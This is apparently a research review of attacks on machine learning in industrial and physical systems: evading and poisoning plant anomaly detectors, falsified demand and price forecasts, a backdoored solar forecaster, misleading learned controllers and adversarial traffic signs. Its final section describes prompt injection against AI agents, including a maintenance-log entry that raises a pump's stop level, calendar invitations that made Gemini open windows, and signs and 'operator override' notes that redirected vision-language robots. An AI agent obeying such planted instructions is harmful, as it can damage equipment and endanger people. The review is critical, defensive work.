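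Working out by hand which messages to delay, and when, is hard, so the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favours those that scored highest. The reward rose with the disturbance to the process and fell with the chance of detection. One program, the scheduler, decided when to act and how long the delay lasted, and another, the disturber, chose which messages to hold back. A single program doing both jobs needed about 1,200 rounds of practice, compared with 450 for the pair, and the detectors caught it much more often.

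The researchers trained both programs in a simulation of the plant, against stand-in detectors, then tested them on the real equipment with new detectors and under changed conditions. They tried a cautious strategy, "low and slow", and a more aggressive one, "smash and grab". For comparison, they also delayed messages at random, and the five neural detectors caught 84 to 99 per cent of these delays.

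| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall, low and slow | Recall, smash and grab | Reported fall in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.69–0.70 | 0.70 | 17–28% |
| Grey-box | 0.28–0.37 | about 0.60 | 29–69% |
| White-box | 0.001 or less | about 0.002 | up to 99.95% |

The percentages are relative to the results for random delays, so they measure the benefit of training the attacker. Two of the endpoints need correcting. The 28 per cent leaves out one detector, ResNet, whose recall fell by almost 30 per cent in the black-box tests. The 69 per cent seems to come from a misprint, a recall of 0.2941 where the other scores in the same row imply 0.594. Another detector's recall fell by 68 per cent, so correcting the misprint barely changes that endpoint.

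The increase in false alarms is harder to explain. Precision, the share of alarms that are real, was between 0.82 and 0.997 with random delays but only about 0.51 in the black-box tests. A stealthier attacker should reduce the number of correct alarms without creating many false ones. If the number of false alarms had stayed the same, the precision of one detector, a convolutional network, would have fallen only from 0.984 to about 0.98. Something else probably changed between the two tests, perhaps the process conditions or the mix of data, and that change, rather than the attacker's skill, may explain some of the fall in recall.

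A detector with a recall of 0.70 may also be less useful than that figure suggests. If half of the test data came from attacks, a detector with these scores would raise an alarm 70 per cent of the time during an attack and 68 per cent of the time without one, so operators would soon ignore it.

The physical effects were modest. Over 100 runs, the low and slow attack made the process miss its set points by about 3 per cent, and the smash and grab attack by about 9 per cent. An error of 3 per cent could ruin a batch of medicine, but many other mixtures would tolerate it. In the validation runs the researchers used for tuning, their chosen version of low and slow reduced throughput by 4.1 per cent and increased equipment cycles by 7.9 per cent, which would shorten the life of a valve that lasts for a fixed number of cycles by roughly 7 per cent.

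The attacker must already be on the field network, between the PLC and the sensors and valves. Pasikhani and colleagues list several ways to gain this access but did not test them. Someone with that access could usually cause more damage more quickly by other means, so the method suits an attacker who wants a plant to perform slightly badly for months without anyone knowing why. The researchers expect it to also work in blending, dosing and filtration, where timing varies anyway, but to be harder in fast motion control and safety loops, where a delay of a few milliseconds may stand out.

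The study covers only neural detectors. It omits detectors based on physical invariants or side channels, such as the magnetic field around a PLC. Either type could plausibly detect a valve that responds late, whatever the network traffic looks like.

*Baiting AI* describes an AI-assisted attack that also evades a learned detector. The PLC that the attack misleads contains no machine learning.

### Teaching the detector the wrong normal

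Evasion has to succeed every time the detector checks new data, whereas poisoning alters the detector beforehand, through the data operators use to train or retrain it. Suppose operators retrain the tank's detector every week. An attacker reports the level one centimetre too low in the first week, two in the second, and so on. Each increase is too small to trigger an alarm, so the false readings become part of the next week's normal data. After a few months, the detector could accept an error that would have triggered an alarm at the start.

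In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2021), Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai studied how to poison neural detectors that train while in service, and a 2022 follow-up examined such attacks in more practical terms. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) that many plants instead build their detectors offline from archived records. Errors can enter these archives by accident if someone forgets to label an incident, aligns the labels with the wrong hours or merges two exports carelessly. An intruder who can edit the historian could introduce the same errors on purpose.

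The researchers trained 11 detectors on normal SWaT data and contaminated the data in three ways: adding random attack records, adding the attack records most similar to the average normal record, or adding random noise to some of the normal records. The contamination amounted to 1, 3, 5 or 10 per cent of the normal training data. They measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1.

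| Detector | How it judges a record | F1, clean data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | Reconstructs 30 records in sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | Compares density with 20 neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Angle-based | Compares angles to 10 neighbours | 0.874 | 0.674 |
| Plain autoencoder | Reconstructs one record | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbour | Distance to the fifth-closest record | 0.848 | 0.648 |
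| One-class support vector machine | Boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis | Fits the main patterns in all the data | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | Counts random splits needed to isolate it | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that did best on clean data were mostly the ones that poisoning harmed most. When random attack records made up just 1 per cent of the training data, the F1 scores of the recurrent autoencoder and the three neighbour-based detectors fell to between 0.30 and 0.44. The nearest-neighbour detector is vulnerable because it treats a record as normal if at least five training records are close to it, so a handful of attack records can make a whole attack look normal. Principal component analysis is less sensitive because it summarises all of the data at once, and 1 per cent barely changes the summary. Random noise did little harm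 to any detector, although the researchers tried only one strength.

The way Ozbek and colleagues divided their data probably exaggerates the damage to the neighbour-based detectors. For every detector except the recurrent autoencoder, they split the records at random between training and testing, so a contaminating record could come from the same attack as a test record, a second or two apart. This is a realistic test of an attacker who feeds a detector examples of the exact attack they are planning, but a less realistic one of an old, unlabelled incident that happens to be in the archive when a different attack occurs.

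The study is also lenient because the researchers chose every alarm threshold using clean, labelled data that included attacks. A plant without labelled attacks might use the 99.5 per cent rule from the detector that Erba and colleagues attacked. If attacks made up 1 per cent of the training records and had the largest errors, the threshold would fall in the middle of the attack records and half of them would pass, even if the model itself had learned nothing from them.

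Unlike a skilled attacker, the researchers did not look for the most damaging records to insert, so they call their tests "contamination", though much of the literature would call them "poisoning".

### Possible defences

Adversarial training means adding successful attacks to the training data so that the model learns to recognise them. Erba and colleagues argue that it does not apply to detectors like theirs, which train only on normal data. Later researchers addressed this by generating the attacks themselves.

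In *Baiting AI*, 100 rounds of such training helped most against the grey-box, low-and-slow attacker, raising recall from 0.28–0.37 to 0.43–0.50. Against the black-box attacker, recall hardly changed, but precision rose from about 0.51 to 0.60. Against the white-box attacker, recall was still only 0.05–0.08. The detector's design is therefore worth keeping secret, but a plant should not rely on this, because an intruder who can reach the sensors may also be able to reach the computer that runs the detector.

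Hu, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Strong CPS Defender*, report better results from a similar contest. Their automated attacker searches for varied ways to push a process past its safety limits, and the detector then retrains on the records it got wrong. After training, the detector caught 89 of 103 new attacks on a simulated chemical plant and 38 of 44 on a real robot arm that stacks plastic blocks. However, the attacker was searching for dangerous states, not for false readings that the detector would accept, so the results provide little evidence about white-box evasion. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, propose running this kind of contest continuously inside a simulated copy of the plant.

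Continually retraining a detector helps it adapt to new attacks and worn equipment, but it also lets attackers poison the detector through the new training data. Training on simulated attacks is less risky than training on recent plant data because attackers cannot easily edit the simulated ones. Operators could keep an older version trained on data they trust and investigate when it starts to disagree with the new one. Ozbek and colleagues also call for integrity controls on training data, which are probably the better investment, since none of the stronger detectors in their tests was safe from contamination.

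Invariant checks are attractive because engineers can understand them, and a rule based on the physics of a tank does not change when the training data do. The mined rules in *No Need to Know Physics* failed largely because they had nothing to check when the plant appeared to stand still. A rule requiring the tank level to change while water flows in would catch a frozen level sensor, unless the attacker froze the flow meter as well. Pasikhani and colleagues suggest limits inside the PLC on how late equipment may respond to a command. Such limits would directly address their attack, but they did not test them.

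Combining detectors gave only limited protection in *Baiting AI*. Averaging the scores of three neural networks gave a recall of 0.33 across the attacks. Adjusting the thresholds to recent conditions and smoothing the input raised this to 0.39, and adversarial training raised it to 0.49, or 0.45 if the attacker could adapt too. The best combination, which included a detector trained by reinforcement learning, reached 0.52. The three networks learn from similar data in similar ways, so an attack that fools one is likely to fool the others. Combining a neural network with a principal component detector and a few handwritten rules might work better, especially against poisoning, but Ozbek and colleagues tested their detectors only one at a time.

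None of these methods stops the attacker from changing the readings. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attack on the network, though it would impair normal operation somewhat. An attacker could then target the historian or the detector's own computer.

### Problems with the test data

Most of this research relies on the same few public datasets. According to Kampourakis and colleagues, the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets each represent a narrow range of behaviour. Attacks in HAI often appear as sudden spikes and steady drift, while those in WADI are mostly repetitive. A detector that does well on one dataset may have learned only patterns specific to that testbed.

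The SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets label each moment only as normal or attack. A valve slamming shut and a sensor drifting over several hours get the same label, although the first may need an emergency stop and the second a recalibration. Kampourakis and colleagues trained a simple classifier on SWaT and got an F1 score of 85 per cent for telling attacks from normal operation. When the classifier also had to identify the type of behaviour, the score fell to 38 per cent. On WADI it fell from 85 to 43 per cent, and on HAI from 77 to 58 per cent. They warn that the second task is harder and uses labels they devised, so the drop does not prove that detectors are missing attacks.

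The datasets can make defences look more effective than they are because few of the recorded attackers tried to hide. *No Need to Know Physics* criticises this and proposes adding disguised attacks to two of the datasets. BATADAL originally included some disguised readings, but Erba and colleagues recreated it without them so that they could add their own.

Weak detectors can also make attacks look more effective than they are. In the two studies by Erba and others, most of the detectors flagged between 28 and 68 per cent of attack time steps before anyone tried to evade them. Cutting such a score to almost nothing is less impressive than defeating a good alarm. The live WADI detector also produced two ten-minute false alarms in seven quiet hours, or about seven a day, so staff might have stopped paying attention to it even without an attacker.

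Recall can also mislead because it usually counts time steps rather than attacks. Suppose an attack on the tank lasts 100 minutes and the detector flags 14 of them. Its recall is 0.14, which looks like a clear success for the attacker. But an operator would have had plenty of time to close the valve if those were the first 14 minutes, whereas the tank may already have overflowed if they were the last 14.

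## Misleading forecasts, learned controllers and cameras

Some models help decide what equipment does. A demand forecast determines which power stations run tomorrow, a learned controller changes a traffic light, and a camera system detects a stop sign for a driver or a car. A wrong output from one of these models can cause physical harm on its own, unless something between the model and the equipment prevents it. An anomaly detector does not control equipment, so an attacker who fools it only stops it from warning staff.

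### Forecasts of demand and price

Many power stations are slow to start, so grid operators choose which ones to run a day ahead, using a forecast of demand. Demand depends heavily on the weather, so forecasting models use temperature data, mostly from outside services. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, showed that changing only the temperatures could badly mislead the models.

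The researchers trained three neural networks on Swiss demand and weather data from 2015 to 2017. Their attacker did not know the networks' parameters, but could either calculate false temperatures using a substitute model trained on past data, or query the real model with slightly different temperatures to see which changes moved the forecast most. Changing the temperatures by at most 4°F (about 2°C) raised the average forecasting error from 1.5–1.7 per cent to 9–13 per cent.

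The researchers then used the false forecasts to schedule seven generators on a simulated grid. When the attacker raised the forecast, the operator started unneeded generators, which wasted money. Lowering the forecast was worse, because too few generators were running to meet the real demand. In a 70-day test, the operator had to cut off some customers on 19 days if the attacker used a substitute model, and on 22 days if the attacker queried the real one.

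These figures probably overstate the danger. The simulated operator kept a reserve of only 3 per cent of forecast demand, which a forecast error of 10 per cent could easily exceed. It could also use only the generators scheduled the day before, whereas a real operator who saw demand exceeding the forecast could start fast-starting plants or buy power from neighbours. In addition, the substitute model was trained on the same data as the real one, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack could work less well with other data.

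A grid has much less margin for error after a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, simulated the recovery of a 123-bus local network divided into four microgrids, each restarting from its own generators in planned stages. The attacker changed a few of the weather values in the 72 hours of data used to forecast demand. In the worst case, changing four values left 81 per cent of a microgrid's demand without power. Another microgrid recovered fully despite the attack.

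In the worst case, the plan expected a load of 2,822 kilowatts and the actual load was 2,844, an error of less than 1 per cent. The units that keep the microgrid stable could not raise their output fast enough to cover the difference, although an error of 21 kilowatts one stage earlier had done no harm. A plan that fails because of such a small error would probably also fail without an attacker, since even the good forecasts in the Swiss study had larger errors. The result therefore reflects the lack of spare capacity more than the attack.

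Factories use forecasts too, for example to run energy-hungry equipment when electricity is cheap. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) attacked a neural network that predicts German electricity prices, then used its forecasts to schedule a simulated factory. They compared two white-box attacks. The first made the forecast as wrong as possible, and the second tried to invert the day's price pattern so that cheap hours looked expensive and expensive hours looked cheap.

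The first attack produced forecasting errors two to three times larger but did less financial damage. For example, the true prices in three hours might be 40, 60 and 80 euros. If the attacker adds 30 to each forecast, the factory still correctly runs hardest in the first hour. If the attacker reverses the forecasts to 80, 60 and 40, the factory runs hardest in the most expensive hour, although the average forecast is still correct. When the changes were small enough to escape a human's notice, the factory kept about 90 per cent of its savings. The most flexible factory in the study saved 8.3 per cent of its electricity costs without an attack, so such an attack cost it less than 1 per cent of its bill.

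The factory was also in no physical danger, because of where the forecast entered the calculation. The schedule minimises the total cost

$$\min_{p}\ \sum_t c_t\,p_t$$

where c is the forecast price and p the power used in each hour, subject to fixed limits on production, storage and how quickly the equipment can change speed. A false price changes the cost but not the limits, so the factory follows a safe but expensive schedule. In the Swiss study, the forecast was itself one of the limits, since the scheduled generation had to equal the forecast demand. If that number is wrong, the schedule may not work at all.

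An attacker can also build the error into the model. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, used poisoned training data to plant a backdoor in models that forecast solar power and other local resources for a distribution network. When a trigger pattern appears in the model's recent input, the model produces a forecast that the attacker has chosen to cause damage. In one simulated case, the model predicted too much solar power, so the network's batteries did not charge enough in advance. The operator bought electricity at peak prices, and the network interrupted electric car charging.

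Averaged over four simulated networks, the backdoor raised the cost of supplying power to 18.5 per cent above the lowest possible, compared with 1.3 per cent for a clean model. Voltages went outside their limits less than 1 per cent of the time. The outcome was worse in a variant where the operator could not reduce car charging, because the scheduling software found no workable plan. An earlier backdoor method pushed the forecast further from the truth but did less damage, which fits Kortmann and Cramer's result.

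Attackers do target companies that supply forecasts. *A Self-scaled Approximate $\ell_0$ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major American provider of demand forecasts. But an attack on such a company is not evidence that anyone has altered a forecast to disrupt a grid.

### Controllers that learn by trial and error

A forecast usually passes through scheduling software and often a human before anything happens. A controller trained by reinforcement learning can choose the next action itself, and each action affects the situation in which it makes the next choice:

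$$s_{t+1} = F\big(s_t,\ \pi(s_t + d_t)\big)$$

Here s is the true state of the process, d is the false part of the reading, π is the rule the controller has learned and F is how the process responds. If the attacker stops after one step, d returns to zero but the state has already changed. For example, if a traffic light stays green for an empty road, the queue on the other road is longer when the light next changes.

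The same error can be harmless at one moment and serious at another. Running a pump too fast does little damage when the tank is half empty but may cause an overflow when it is nearly full. Many learned controllers also choose from a short list of actions, so a false reading has no effect unless it changes which action the controller chooses. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with showing that small changes at critical decision points could lead a learned agent to a worse course of action.

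The effect of an attack also depends on which readings the attacker changes. In a robot navigation test in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), changes spread evenly over all the robot's readings caused small detours, while changes of the same total size made mostly to the readings from in front of the robot severely disrupted its navigation.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) compared constant and selective attacks on a learned controller that reroutes power to relieve overloaded lines. They ran a simulated 14-bus grid 35 times, for up to four simulated weeks in five-minute steps. One attacker changed readings by up to 10 per cent at every step. Another used reinforcement learning to decide when to attack and what to change.

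The constant attack left the controller's total reward and the time before the grid failed above 90 per cent of normal, while the selective attack cut both to below 30 per cent. The constant attack changed fewer than two of the controller's decisions per 1,000 steps, and the selective attack changed 53.

The selective attacker could also make more drastic changes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. It could replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, though a control room might well notice either. A third attacker, which introduced random faults, offers a partial check. Some of its faults also set readings to zero, and at its most active it changed 34 decisions per 1,000 steps, but the controller did far better than under the selective attack. Choosing well therefore seems to matter, although the study can't separate the effect of when the attacker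 struck from the effect of what it changed.

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) reached a different conclusion about timing in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, which simulated a real junction in Cologne where vehicles report their positions by radio. Every ten seconds, a learned controller receives the queue length in each of eight lanes and how long the first car has waited, then chooses which directions get a green light. The attacker could only add imaginary vehicles to the queues on one road.

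With up to ten imaginary vehicles per lane, the average wait rose from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds, and with up to twenty it rose to 27.2 seconds. Almost all of the extra delay fell on the other three roads. With up to ten per lane, the average wait on those roads rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's own road fell slightly, so a selfish driver could use the attack as easily as a saboteur.

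The attacker needed little knowledge of the controller. One version trained a substitute model by watching the traffic lights and used it to calculate false reports. Another reported the longest queue allowed at every step and was at least as damaging, with a wait of 17.5 seconds. An attacker with full access to the controller's parameters did about equally well. A controller that counts vehicles without machine learning would presumably have a similar weakness, since the false reports themselves cause the damage.

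An attack limited to "critical" moments had almost no effect, altering about 4 per cent of the decisions and leaving the average wait at 5.2 seconds. The method looked for moments when the substitute model scored its options almost equally, and there were few of these because the controller was well trained. The result shows that an attacker may have trouble finding the right moments, and that attacking continuously can work better when queues build up. It does not show that timing is unimportant, because the method would need retuning, as Saleh and colleagues note.

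The attack causes delay rather than a collision because the controller can only choose between eight combinations of lights, none of which lets conflicting traffic go at once. Even under attack, the junction worked better than with fixed timings, which gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds. The attacker also needs more than the radio in an ordinary car. Saleh and colleagues assume either a compromised device that reports the whole queue or a transmitter that can pose as several vehicles.

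### Traffic signs and real cars

Researchers have also tested attacks like the Belfer Center's taped stop sign on commercial cars. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled one car's recognition system in real driving conditions. Most other studies tested only academic models.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested whether these attacks work on ordinary cars. The researchers reproduced three published methods that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a camera. They calculated the sticker patterns on two publicly available types of model, put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, and drove four recent cars from major brands past them. Not every car recognised both signs, which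 left 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign. The researchers tried each combination three times.

Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers reported for their attacks on unfamiliar academic models.

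One possible reason is that the cars remember signs. In three of the four, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, until the car had passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment of the approach. A fake sign only has to work once. If an attack succeeds with probability x in each of m moments, and the moments are independent, the chances of overall success are

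$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of success at each of five moments, they would hide a real sign about 3 per cent of the time and make a fake one appear about 97 per cent of the time.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the car that the attacks fooled did remember stop signs, and the only car that did not remember them resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' models and the academic ones probably matter at least as much, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect the commercial systems to check.

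Two other limits make the test less reassuring than it looks. The cars drove at 5 mph, so they took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres. At 30 mph they would take less than four, and the stickers would have to work for a much shorter time. The researchers also did not try fake signs on the cars, although by their own analysis these should be easier. On the other hand, they counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, and an attentive driver would still see a stop sign with stickers on it.

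### Inspection cameras in factories

Factories use cameras to check parts for defects. If an attacker makes a defective part look normal, the part can reach a customer. If a good part looks defective, the factory throws it away or stops the line for no reason.

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested inspection models that learn from only a few example images. The attacks changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255 in two public collections of product photographs (MVTec-AD and VisA). With a defence that cleans up the model's internal description of the image, detection under attack scored 78.4 per cent on MVTec-AD and 62.5 per cent on VisA, where guessing scores 50. Adding a second defence, which shifts the image and combines the results, made the model better at locating defects but slightly worse at deciding whether an MVTec-AD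 part had one.

A score of 62.5 would be of little use on a production line, but the attack is hard to carry out there. The attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the model, and someone with that access could probably replace the image with one of a good part. Changing the part or the lighting would not require that access, but a pattern calculated for exact pixel values might not work once printed, under glare or from a slightly different camera angle.

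Inspection models can also fail without an attacker. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a large gap between test datasets and factories, partly because the datasets contain too few real defects. According to *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a good benchmark score does not show that a model will handle different lighting, sensor noise or unfamiliar defects. A saboteur might therefore get a defect past the camera without using an adversarial pattern, and the factory might mistake the sabotage for an ordinary model error.

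### From simulation to a product on sale

All the forecasting, grid and traffic studies above used simulations. The closest comparison on real industrial equipment is the delayed-message attack in *Baiting AI*, but it targeted the timing of a conventional controller.

| Test | Result | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Swiss grid | Customers cut off on 19–22 of 70 days | Fast backup plants, imports and limits on power lines |
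| Simulated junction in Cologne | Average wait rises from 5.3 to 15.4 seconds | Checks on reports and the work of gaining access |
| Physical mixing testbed | Process misses its set points by 3–9 per cent | The break-in |
| Four cars on sale | 2 of 30 attack combinations work | Normal speeds, fake signs and the driver's reaction |

The studies measure different kinds of harm, so their results cannot be compared on a single scale. But two of them show that an attack can do much less damage under more realistic conditions. At the Cologne junction, an attacker who knew the model and could set any reading to any value raised the average wait to 56 seconds. When the same attacker could only add vehicles on one road, the average wait was 17 seconds, because most of the damage had depended on changes that nobody at the roadside could make.

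The sign attacks succeeded less often as the tests became more realistic. When Wang and colleagues tried the three hiding methods on six academic models that the attacker had not seen, the stickers hid the sign in about 39 per cent of camera frames. The success rate fell to about 13 per cent when the calculation included the effect of memory, and it was 6.7 per cent on the real cars. Most papers report only the share of frames in which the sign is hidden, which is a poor guide to whether a car will miss it.

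A testbed includes the noise, delays and worn valves that a simulation simplifies, and a commercial product adds software, other safeguards and a model that the attacker cannot inspect. These usually make an attack harder, but not always. The Swiss simulation, for example, ignored the limits of power lines, which could make a bad schedule worse in a real grid. One of the two successful sign attacks had worked less than 20 per cent of the time on unfamiliar academic models in its original paper, but it fooled the real car on every run. A low average success rate therefore does not show that a particular product is safe, especially since someone who finds an attack that works on one car can use it on every car of that model.

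### How often these models are in control

Forecasting models are common in power systems, but learned controllers that act directly on equipment still seem to be rare. Deloitte's figure of 18 per cent of manufacturers is the closest to a count, but it could include much more than reinforcement learning.

Heating and cooling buildings is one of the more advanced uses of learned controllers. The title of *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) refers to a trial in homes, so the work has moved beyond simulation. But *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026), whose own results come from a simulation, notes that neural networks remain difficult to use in such systems because the networks lack formal safety guarantees.

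*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) found that learned controllers in buildings usually run on top of a conventional controller, which adjusts their commands to keep them within the system's limits. This restricts what an attacker can achieve by fooling the learned controller, provided the conventional one does not rely on the same false readings.

Learned controllers are further behind in power grids. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a significant gap between researchers' test cases and real grids. In a 2026 competition, the controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) completed 189 of 208 scenarios by simulating the effects of possible actions. Adding learned components brought no detectable benefit. Tjhay and colleagues expect a human dispatcher to accept or reject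 the AI's recommendations, a step they left out of their simulated attacks.

Machine vision is much more widespread. Wang and colleagues found evidence of camera-based sign recognition in cars from 13 of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. In many of these cars, the system only shows the sign to the driver, but some, including Teslas, can also react to the sign automatically.

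## Hidden instructions to AI agents that operate equipment

In this section, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that fetch a document, send a message or change a setting. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. Stickers that hide a stop sign from a car's camera have to disturb how a model recognises shapes, but if the model can also read, an attacker may be able to use written instructions instead.

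### From a log entry to a pump

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to read the week's maintenance log for the tank and make any set-point changes listed in it. The agent uses a tool to fetch the log. An attacker with a contractor's password has added an entry with an instruction to raise H, the level at which the pump stops, above the rim of the tank.

The model receives the engineer's request and the log as one sequence of text. Developers train models to give the user's request priority over text in documents, but this learned tendency sometimes fails. If it fails here, the model writes a tool call containing the new value of H. Ordinary software checks that the call has the right format and that the agent has permission, then sends the value to the PLC. The PLC follows its rule, and the tank overflows unless the float switch cuts the power.

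*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying fault as a mismatch of authority. A user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent consults an outside source that has no right to direct it but influences it anyway. Because the agent already has access to the control network, the attacker needs only a way to write something the agent will read, and does not have to be in contact with the agent when it reads it.

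*CounterSteer* (2026) distinguishes two ways the attack can succeed. The agent may call a tool the attacker chose, or it may call the right tool with a value the attacker chose. The second is probably harder to notice in a plant, because the engineer was expecting the agent to change a set point.

### Calendar invitations that opened windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes the clearest physical demonstration, an attack on Google's Gemini assistants in a home. The researchers used only their own accounts and devices. Gemini had a separate agent for each service, such as the calendar or home appliances, and a central model, the orchestrator, that planned the work and called the agents.

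The attack began with a meeting invitation whose title contained instructions to wait until the user typed an everyday reply, such as "thanks", and then use the home agent. When the user asked about upcoming events, the calendar agent fetched their titles and passed them to the orchestrator. When the user then thanked the assistant, it opened the windows, started the boiler or turned on the lights.

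Google had tried to prevent one agent from triggering another. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's working text was private. But the orchestrator had to read the calendar agent's output to answer the user, and that output included the title the attacker had written.

Nassi and colleagues describe 14 scenarios, most of them digital, such as stealing emails or starting a video call. They rate four as critical, two as very high, four as high, three as medium and one as low. The critical scenarios include opening the windows, and the high-rated ones include controlling the boiler and lights. They report that 73 per cent of the threats are high to critical, but ten of 14 is 71 per cent. They demonstrated the video call through both an invitation and an email, and counting it twice would give 11 of 15, or 73 per cent.

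These ratings are a weaker guide to physical danger than they seem. Each reflects the worst of four kinds of impact, and the windows are rated critical because somebody could photograph the resident through them. The safety impact, that a burglar could climb in, is rated one level lower. The "likelihood" score measures how easy an attack is, not how often anyone tries it. Users can also limit their calendars to invitations from known senders. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) notes that the instructions take effect only if the assistant retrieves the event. According to DIGIT, Google said at the time that it had not seen such attacks in the wild.

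The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google then added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for injected prompts. It says it tested these measures extensively, though internally.

Nassi and colleagues estimate that five defences together would reduce every scenario to medium risk or lower, but they did not test this by repeating the attacks. With the defences, their likelihood score, an average of six factors, falls to 1.17, and anything below 1.2 counts as "unlikely". One more point on any factor would return the windows scenario to high risk. One of the defences is to keep each agent's context private and share only its output, but they say Gemini already worked this way when they attacked it.

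### Signs and notes in front of robots

A robot that plans with a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) can pick up instructions from its surroundings. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a small robotic vehicle with another vehicle blocking its path. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly ordered the vehicle to proceed in 4 per cent of cases. This rose to 88 per cent with a printed sign on the obstacle and 93 per cent with a sign at the side of the path. For InternVL, a smaller open model, the rate was 17 per cent without a sign, 54 per cent with one on the obstacle and 42 per cent with one at the side of the path.

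In one case GPT-4o read the sign, noted that moving forward could cause a collision, and still told the vehicle to proceed, treating the sign as evidence that the way was safe. In a simulated emergency landing, a drone always went to a clear roof rather than one covered in debris. When the researchers put a sign on the debris-covered roof declaring it safe, the drone went there in 92 per cent of runs.

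The attacker designing these signs knew the instructions that the vehicle's developers had given the model, and could query the model beforehand to find effective wording and colours. Wording mattered most. On photographs of landing sites, signs with badly chosen words succeeded about 6 per cent of the time even in the best colours, while signs with well-chosen words succeeded 26 per cent of the time in plain black and white and 73 per cent of the time in good colours.

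Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, used plain printed notes without any such search. They photographed a robot arm's workspace containing fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, then asked three models where the arm should put a piece of fruit, without moving the arm itself. Across 20 different notes, the attack succeeded in 27.0 per cent of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. A harmless note never changed the result.

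An attacker would choose the notes most likely to work, so the averages understate the risk. A note posing as an override from the operator succeeded in 80 per cent of trials across the three models. Notes that looked like ordinary basket labels never worked, because the arm's operator had already said where the fruit should go or given a rule for it. A sign could influence the drone because it had to decide for itself which roof was safe.

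The models explained their choices, which let the researchers split each success rate into how often a model mentioned the note and how often it then obeyed. GPT-4o mentioned the note in 35 per cent of trials and obeyed it in 77 per cent of those, which gives the overall 27 per cent. Qwen mentioned it in 24 per cent and obeyed in only 21 per cent of those. The two models therefore differed more in how often they deferred to the note than in how often they noticed it. GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator spelled out the sorting rule, apparently because a note could then rewrite it.

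Text placed in one robot's observations can also change what other robots do. In the kitchen simulated in *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026), this was possible because a single call to a model chose the next action for every robot. Giving each robot its own call made the attack less successful but did not eliminate it. The researchers inserted the text directly instead of having a camera read it, so they treat their success rates as an upper limit.

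GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Nagaraja and colleagues used its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may resist these notes better, as Qwen did, but results varied between three models shown the same photographs, which suggests that a buyer would have to test the specific model in the robot.

### Agents in factories and utilities

Most plants have not formally put AI agents into their control systems, according to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Ready or Not, AI Agents Are Here for OT*. The IEEE Computer Society says most industrial deployments are at an early stage and moving slowly from passive dashboards to autonomous control.

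*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports that most industrial language-model tools read existing documents to produce new ones. An injected instruction could make such a tool leave out a requirement or falsify a figure, and later stages of production may rely on the altered document. The paper found no earlier work that directly examined this risk.

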